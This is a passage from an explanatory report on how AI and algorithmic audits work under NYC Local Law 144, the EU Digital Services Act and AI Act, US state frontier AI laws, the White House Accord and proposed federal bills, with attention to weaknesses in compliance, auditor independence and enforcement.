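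Local Law 144 requires the calculation but sets no pass mark, so the hospital can go on using the software even if the auditor publishes a ratio of 0.75. The work is closer to agreed-upon procedures than to an audit, because the auditor reports figures and nobody has to conclude whether they are acceptable.

A ratio near 1 can also be misleading. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 and would be useless. City rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same product, which can hide opposite biases. If one employer's software selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, and another's selects 25 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, the pooled ratio is 1.0. The audits don't cover age or disability.

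Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every published audit they could find up to early November 2024, 44 reports covering 116 audits. They note that some of the auditors have argued these audits don't fully evaluate a hiring tool.

### Why a missing audit proves little

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were obeying the law. They had 155 student investigators check the websites and job listings of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than one in 20, and notices to applicants from 13.

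It is unclear how many of the 95% of employers with missing audits are breaking the law, because an employer may not use this kind of software or may use it in a way the law doesn't cover. Under the city's rules, an employer is covered only if it relies solely on the software's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to report or explain that decision.

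Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so the compliance rate is unknown. The 18 posted audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covered 20 of the employers, and 9% if it covered 200.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the researchers found that most employers who posted something buried the information among other disclosures or wrote it in legal and technical jargon. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, so the employers with the worst results have the strongest reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them.

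The city could fix much of this without changing the audits. It could require every employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement, even if the employer thinks it is exempt, in which case it would have to explain why. An inspector could then check a random sample of the claimed exemptions.

### The comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective". The comptroller criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks.

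The department had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one compliance issue. The comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA. One company could account for several instances, and some may not be violations, because the team would have faced the same uncertainty about who is covered. Even so, the difference suggests that the department's reviewers weren't looking very hard.

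The department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's press release, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. An enforcer most needs to find these employers but can't rely on complaints to do so, because applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain.

The fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. RiskTemplate says they accrue daily, so an employer that ignored the law for a year could owe a large sum, but only if the department caught it. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. DCI sells these audits, so it gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

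### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The strictest rules in the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) cover online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission publicly names these platforms, so anyone can see which ones must be audited. Instagram therefore can't decide privately that it isn't covered, the way an employer in New York can.

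Each of these platforms must hire and pay an independent auditor every year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor must judge compliance with all the platform's DSA obligations at a "reasonable level of assurance", the higher of the two levels accountants use. These obligations range from publishing a contact address to assessing how the service affects elections, public health and children.

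The Act also specifies what the audit report must contain. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the list, which includes the period covered, the main findings, any outside parties the auditor consulted, and an opinion that must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable. An auditor who can't judge some part of the platform must explain why.

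If the auditor's opinion is anything other than positive, the platform has a month to say what it will do. It may reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes an alternative. It must then publish the audit report and its response, with confidential parts removed. Outsiders can therefore read both the criticism and the platform's response, which most voluntary AI audits don't allow.

The overall opinion is much less informative than the findings under it. A platform that fails one minor duty and one that fails a dozen serious ones can both get a "negative" opinion, so counting negative opinions would reveal little about which platforms are safe. A better way to compare two platforms is to read what each auditor found on the duties that matter, such as protecting minors, and note where the auditor gave no conclusion.

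### How deeply the DSA auditors looked

*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined four reports that platforms published in late 2024, after the first round of audits. The four included the accounting firm EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok. The researchers focused on duties that depend on algorithms, such as letting users choose a feed that isn't based on profiling. They found that the auditors used inconsistent methods and their work lacked technical depth.

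They recommend testing the platform's behaviour with simulated users. To test the rule on profiling, an auditor could open 100 accounts, switch them all to the non-profiled feed, and have half watch only football videos and the other half only cookery. If the platform then showed the two groups different feeds, the setting wouldn't be working. An auditor who only read the platform's policy and took a screenshot of the switch would miss this.

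Four reports are a small sample. According to the references in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), EY alone also audited Apple's App Store, Pinterest, Snapchat, YouTube and several other Google services. But these four reports cover some of the largest social networks, where shallow testing matters most.

Sample size is a related problem. If an auditor checks 50 of a platform's decisions to remove a post and finds that staff handled all 50 properly, the true error rate could still be almost 6%. On a platform that makes a million such decisions a day, that would be nearly 60,000 mistakes daily. A user whose posts keep disappearing could therefore reasonably dispute a result that the auditor reasonably called "positive".

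Some DSA duties are also too vague for auditors to verify by sampling. Platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for "effective". Two competent auditors could defend opposite conclusions about whether a platform complied, so reasonable assurance means little for these duties.

In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X over its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. The Commission relied on its own powers of investigation rather than on the audits, and had opened the case in December 2023, before any platform had published an audit. An audit report could still give it a starting point for an investigation.

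### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI by use and sets its heaviest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Makers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. Most of them may assess their own compliance.

- **Self-assessment** is the rule for systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts. The maker checks its own documents and signs a declaration.
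- **Biometric systems**, such as those that recognise faces or emotions, need an outside assessor unless the maker has fully followed official European standards, in which case it may choose self-assessment.
- **AI inside products that EU safety law already covers**, such as medical devices and lifts, follows that law. If the product needs an outside assessor, so does the AI.

The outside assessors, called notified bodies, are mostly commercial testing and certification companies that a national authority has approved. The maker chooses its notified body and pays it. Notified bodies get better access than most AI evaluators. They can see the training and test data, and can ask for the trained model with its parameters if everything else proves insufficient.

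Software that helps decide how soon a patient sees a doctor is probably a medical device, so the maker of the hospital's sorting system would probably need a notified body. The hospital can check whether one took part by looking at the CE mark, which products sold under these rules carry. A four-digit number after the mark identifies the notified body, and a mark without a number means that the maker assessed itself. The certificate is valid for at most five years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. The maker doesn't have to publish the notified body's report, so the hospital would have to ask for it.

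The Act also allows the kind of private decision that weakened New York's law. The maker of a system in a listed area, such as hiring, may conclude that the system isn't high-risk because it only does a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a human decision. The maker has to write down its reasons. This is better than New York's law, which requires no such record, but an authority still has to ask to see them.

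As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk rules to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI inside regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates, to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Older guides may therefore be out of date, and a buyer should check the current consolidated text before writing a date into a contract. On either schedule, the rules are too new to have a record like New York's.

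### Outside evaluators in the EU's code of practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them for large-scale risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

Under the code, a developer tests these models itself and also has qualified, independent outside evaluators test them. It doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to, and no riskier than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and properly for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

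The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but it also rewards developers who search half-heartedly. A developer could fail to find an evaluator because it offered a five-day contract and a confidentiality clause that no evaluator would accept. The code requires developers to send the EU's AI Office either the evaluators' reports or a justification for having none, so officials can at least question a weak justification. The public doesn't automatically see either document.

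### State laws in the United States

California and New York have laws on the largest AI developers, but neither requires an audit. An earlier draft of California's law, SB 53, would have required yearly audits from 2030. The delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York signed a yearly audit requirement into law in December 2025 but removed it in March 2026, before the law took effect. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two laws.

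Illinois kept the audit requirement in its frontier AI law. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* describes the law, signed in July 2026, as the first in the country to require yearly independent audits of leading developers.

| State | Outside audit | What developers must disclose | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | None required | How far outside evaluators took part in risk assessments | January 2026 |
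| New York (RAISE Act) | None required | The same | January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Every year | The same, plus a redacted summary of the audit; the state gets the full report | Audits from 2028 |

In all three states, these duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These thresholds, like the DSA's user threshold, make it fairly clear who is covered.

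Compliance with the disclosure rule in California and New York is weak evidence of anything beyond the disclosure itself, because a developer that used no outside evaluator can comply by saying so. The rule is still useful because readers can compare what a developer says about its evaluators with what the evaluators say about their access, such as SecureBio's statement that it had four days with Astra.

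In Illinois, the auditor will check whether a developer complies with the safety framework it wrote, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, but the developer sets those thresholds and can choose lenient ones.

TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, objected to the audit requirement because private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The DSA audits suggest that this is a real danger. But that is a reason to make the criteria more precise, and TechNet's members would be well placed to suggest how. Some of the questions are factual, such as whether, before releasing a model, a company ran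 the tests it had promised in its framework.

California has since passed laws on the auditors themselves, creating the register and the voluntary tier of licensed verifiers described earlier. Registered auditors will have to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq. That would allow someone to reopen an audit long after a failure. Days after signing the laws, Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up parts of them by about a year and raised the possibility of putting verifiers inside AI companies.

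A California law signed in September 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and company, to have independent child safety audits. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* calls this the first such requirement in the country.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports.

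The Accord carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The companies have since promised to announce a roadmap for their safety controls, but they haven't promised to publish the auditors' findings.

In early December, the companies agreed on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first board committee review by 31 January. Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* reports that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

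Each company will choose its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will apply. An auditor who wants the job has little room to ask for strict standards, and the company can write them knowing who will check them. The board review could also happen before the auditor has found anything. It would be better to publish the standards first, then hire the auditor and set a date for the report.

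The Accord may still do some good. Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract, and a company that has signed one has at least identified an outside party who is expected to know how its controls work.

### Three proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ most on who would do the checking.

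Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private verifiers. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the July 2026 version, which Trahan has since revised. It explains that under that version, a licensed verifier would judge whether a developer's safety framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk, and a separate auditor would certify that the developer was following it. This would address the main gap in the Illinois law, because someone other than the developer would judge the framework itself. A Commerce official would license and oversee the verifiers, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). But the revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, so the verifiers would have a lot of freedom to decide what "good enough" means.

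Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses private verifiers, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer without a result couldn't sell its model, a consequence no New York employer faced. A bad result would also do the developer more harm, which would increase the pressure on the verifier.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The developer would neither choose nor pay the evaluator. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into force, by which time companies will have replaced several generations of models, and the government would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as everyone else.

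### Choosing the auditor and checking the audits

The company being audited generally picks its own auditor, except under SAFE AI and in a few cases under the AI Act where a public authority does the assessment. The DSA has the most careful rules on auditor independence. An auditor's fee can't depend on the result, the auditor can't sell the platform related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat had a three-year limit, and auditors there still filed false passes.

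Audit requirements have also produced concentrated markets. Three firms wrote more than half of New York's published hiring audits, according to AI Audits USA. A large auditor depends less on any one client than a small one does. But a regulator that wanted to assign auditors at random, as the Gujarat experiment did, would have few to choose from. Banning one of them for poor work would also leave many companies without an audit.

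The repeat check is probably the most useful thing a regulator could copy from Gujarat. New York's comptroller rechecked 32 companies and found far more problems than the city had, and the public learned more about the law from that review than from two years of posted ratios. But the comptroller was checking the enforcer, not the auditors. To check an auditor, a city official with access to the same hiring data could recalculate an impact ratio in an afternoon. On a DSA audit, an official could open the 100 test accounts and compare the result with the auditor's finding. The Commission could do this for a sample of findings, as long as the auditors couldn't predict which ones.
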